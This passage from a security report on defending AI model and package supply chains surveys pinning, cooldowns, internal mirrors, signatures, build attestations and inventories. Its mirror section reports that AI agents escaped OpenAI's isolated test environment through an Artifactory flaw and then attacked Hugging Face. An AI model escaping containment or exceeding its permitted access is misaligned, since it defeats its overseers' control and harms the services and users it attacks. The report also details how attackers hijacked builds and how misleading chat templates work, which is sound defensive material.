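Pinning an exact revision protects a user from later changes to any file in the repository. A user who had pinned the first revision of Mir2k's GGUF models would not have received the malicious template added later, but would still have had the hidden trojan on disk, so someone has to check a revision before pinning it. Pinning also doesn't cover code in other repositories, such as the kernel that a poisoned configuration could make transformers download.

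For packages, developers can pin versions with a lock file, which lists every package with its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file because it records versions but no hashes. PyPI also advises against relying on Git tags, the labels projects put on their releases, because an attacker with write access can move a tag to different code.

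PyPI used the March attack on LiteLLM to estimate how many people don't pin their dependencies. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute, in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. Hnyk's count covered only 46 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

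### Waiting before installing new releases

A cooldown makes an installer ignore any release that is less than a few days old. This works because people usually discover malicious versions of popular packages quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October.

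Python's three main installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now support cooldowns. Conda, an installer popular with data scientists, had only a proposal for one when Nesbitt surveyed the tools. Mamba, a compatible replacement for Conda, added cooldowns in August 2026.

A cooldown stops an attack only if somebody notices it before the cooldown ends, so it doesn't stop a backdoor that stays dormant for months. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that it also does nothing about accidental flaws in packages that are already old enough to install. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also lists compromised build systems as a weakness, but the October LiteLLM release came from a compromised build system and a cooldown would still have blocked it.

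One objection to a cooldown is that it relies on other people not waiting. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users in March. If nearly everybody waited three days, fewer users would encounter malware early, and finding it would depend more on researchers and automated scanners. They monitor popular packages closely but may take longer to find an attack on an obscure one.

Cooldowns also delay repairs. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, exempts security updates, but only those it can identify as security updates. The repair for the kernel flaw in transformers had no public advisory for 81 days, so Dependabot would presumably have treated it as routine. A three-day cooldown would have mattered little compared with the 81 days without an advisory.

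A team can apply the same rule to models by using only revisions that have been public for some time. A week may not be enough for little-known models. The six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter had been online for about two weeks when HiddenLayer found them.

### An internal mirror

An internal mirror is a server that stores approved packages and models. Developers' machines download everything from the mirror and have no direct access to PyPI or Hugging Face, so malware on those machines can't upload stolen files to Hugging Face. The company can enforce cooldowns, scan files and withdraw a bad version in one place.

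The joint guidance similarly advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data on isolated systems, and to keep a registry of the model versions that staff have tested and approved. Staff have to repeat this work for every new version, and if approval takes weeks, developers will be tempted to download models some other way. A malicious file that reviewers miss will also reach the whole company through the mirror, and will seem safe because it came from there.

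The mirror itself can be exploited. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment. According to Techzine, they used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores packages and models. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI described one flaw and JFrog described several. Neither company had confirmed whether these were among the Artifactory flaws that received CVEs on July 27.

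Techzine later reported that attackers were mapping the users and credentials on vulnerable Artifactory servers. The security firm watchTowr advised owners to install the patch immediately and assume attackers had already broken in. Many companies depend on the same few products. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* finds that Artifactory and its competitor Sonatype Nexus run the biggest repositories of Java packages.

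### Signatures and build records

A digital signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher computes a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered a file in transit or in a cache, the check fails.

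A valid signature doesn't show that a file was harmless when it was signed. The attacker who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the imitation with a different key. Users therefore have to check who signed a file as well as whether the signature is valid.

A signature protects only the files it covers. The OpenSSF format can cover weights, configuration and tokenizer together, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then change an unsigned chat template without invalidating the signature.

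NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding the standard to Google's hub, Kaggle. But signatures help only if somebody checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing this check when servers download models is still manual.

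Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on a home computer, somebody usually quantizes it, which means storing the weights less precisely. This person is often a stranger, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. The stranger can sign the new file, but their signature doesn't show that the file faithfully reproduces the original.

Users could check a quantized file by repeating the quantization and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough information to do this. The GGUF format has no field for some of it, such as the compiler settings, which can affect how the program rounds numbers. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, and seven matched exactly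 after they worked out the missing settings. Publishers could therefore make many of these files checkable by recording a few more details.

PyPI supports attestations for packages, which are signed records of the repository and build process that produced a release. In 2025, 17% of uploads had one. If a project normally publishes attestations, a release without one is suspicious. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that a lock file containing attestation information would have alerted users to a malicious release that an attacker had uploaded directly to PyPI.

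Attestations are much less useful if the attacker controls the real build process. On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the TanStack packages got valid attestations:

1. The attackers proposed a code change, and a badly configured build job ran their code.
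2. That code altered files in a cache that the official release job would later use.
3. When the release job ran, the attackers' code stole its short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, so a user who compared them with the expected values would have found nothing wrong. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well build systems resist tampering. npm's attestations meet SLSA level 2, which requires a hosted build service to produce a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the signing keys, which would have blocked the second and third steps. Even level 3 doesn't establish that the source code is harmless.

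### Inventories and slow upgrades

An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists the packages and models that a company uses. It helps the company find affected machines when a flaw becomes public, but it doesn't stop an attack. For the kernel flaw, Pluto Security also advises searching downloaded configuration files for the internal attention setting that the attack used. For each model, the inventory should record the exact revision and who converted the file. It will easily miss a model that a data scientist has just downloaded to a notebook.

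People may not replace an old version even after they find it. Nearly three months after the kernel fix, 23% of weekly transformers installs, or 7–8 million downloads a week, were still vulnerable. Pluto Security blames this on the late CVE.

Pluto Security's other figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the six months before the fix, about 35% of installs were of vulnerable versions. No fixed version existed yet, so almost all the other installs must have been of versions older than 4.56.0. Many users were already behind for reasons unrelated to the CVE. Their old versions happened not to have this flaw, but they also lacked any fixes made since.

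The repair may also have been hard to adopt. Three of the six most downloaded versions of transformers are vulnerable 4.57 releases, and Pluto Security lists no repaired 4.x version. Users of those releases had to move to version 5, and a new major version often breaks existing programs. Developers are cautious about updates in general. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which projects accepted only about a third of automatically proposed updates. A repaired 4.57 release would probably have reached many transformers users sooner.

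### Five attacks compared

The table compares the defences against five attacks. "Hostile package" includes malicious versions of genuine packages.

| Defence | Pickle code | Flaw in a loader | Poisoned configuration | Hostile package | Misleading chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation without credentials | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage, if installation is isolated too | Limits what an agent can do, but not what the user runs elsewhere |
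| Limits on outgoing traffic | Hinder theft | Hinder theft | Hinder theft | Hinder theft | May block further malware |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Reduce the value of theft | Reduce the value of theft | Reduce the value of theft | Reduce the value of theft | Reduce the value of theft |
| Weights-only formats | Stop it | Leave fewer flaws to exploit | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pinning | Stops later swaps | Preserves the flaw | Stops later swaps in that repository | Stops later releases | Stops later swaps |
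| Cooldown | Helps if someone finds the file in time | Delays the repair | Helps if someone finds the file in time | Stops most short-lived attacks | Helps if someone finds the file in time |
| Internal mirror | Blocks unapproved files | Can require repaired versions | Blocks unapproved files | Blocks unapproved releases | Blocks unapproved files |
| Signatures and attestations | Reveal tampering | No effect | Reveal tampering, if they cover the file | Reveal direct uploads, but not hijacked builds | Reveal tampering, if they cover the template |
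| Inventory | Helps with the clean-up | Shows what to update | Helps with the clean-up | Helps with the clean-up | Helps with the clean-up |

Catching a misleading chat template before using the model requires reading the template or scanning it with a tool. Düzgün's free program gguf-radar looks for suspicious templates without running the model. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without any hidden program, leaving the weights unchanged.

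### Who should carry the burden

Official guidance is mostly written for organisations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised the joint guidance in March with seven partners, including the UK's NCSC and the US National Security Agency. The agencies ask organisations to check their suppliers, run software with as few permissions as possible, and agree in contracts who is responsible for what. These steps suit a company buying an AI product, but someone who downloads a free model from an anonymous account has no contract. For such cases, the agencies advise using reputable sources and treating everything from the web as untrusted.

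The US agency CISA isn't among those partners, but it issued separate guidance with the NSA and FBI in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*. That guidance is mainly about protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use, so it is less relevant to malicious code in downloaded files.

Individual users are not well equipped to provide most of the defence. They can choose which model to load and leave a remote-code flag off, but few can judge an unfamiliar configuration setting, and nobody can inspect every dependency. Employers can do more because they control the credentials, the network and the machines on which people load models. Restrictions on these keep working when a library's protections fail.

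Libraries and update tools can protect many more people by changing their defaults. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had tried its optional cooldown by the end of April 2026, nearly ten months after GitHub introduced it. GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default. The year's fixes to transformers and diffusers also protect users by default, but only once people install the new versions.

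Hubs and package registries can act without waiting for users to upgrade. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), so someone who steals a publishing token can no longer add malware to an old, trusted version. Reports from trusted researchers can also trigger an automatic quarantine on PyPI. PyPI used this quarantine for the malicious telnyx releases in March, but they were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the malicious LiteLLM releases.

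Hugging Face can scan a file and remove it before more people download it. It can't guarantee that every model is safe, but it could tell users which files its scanners haven't checked. This matters most to people who run models at home, because they have no employer to set up a mirror or isolate their machines.
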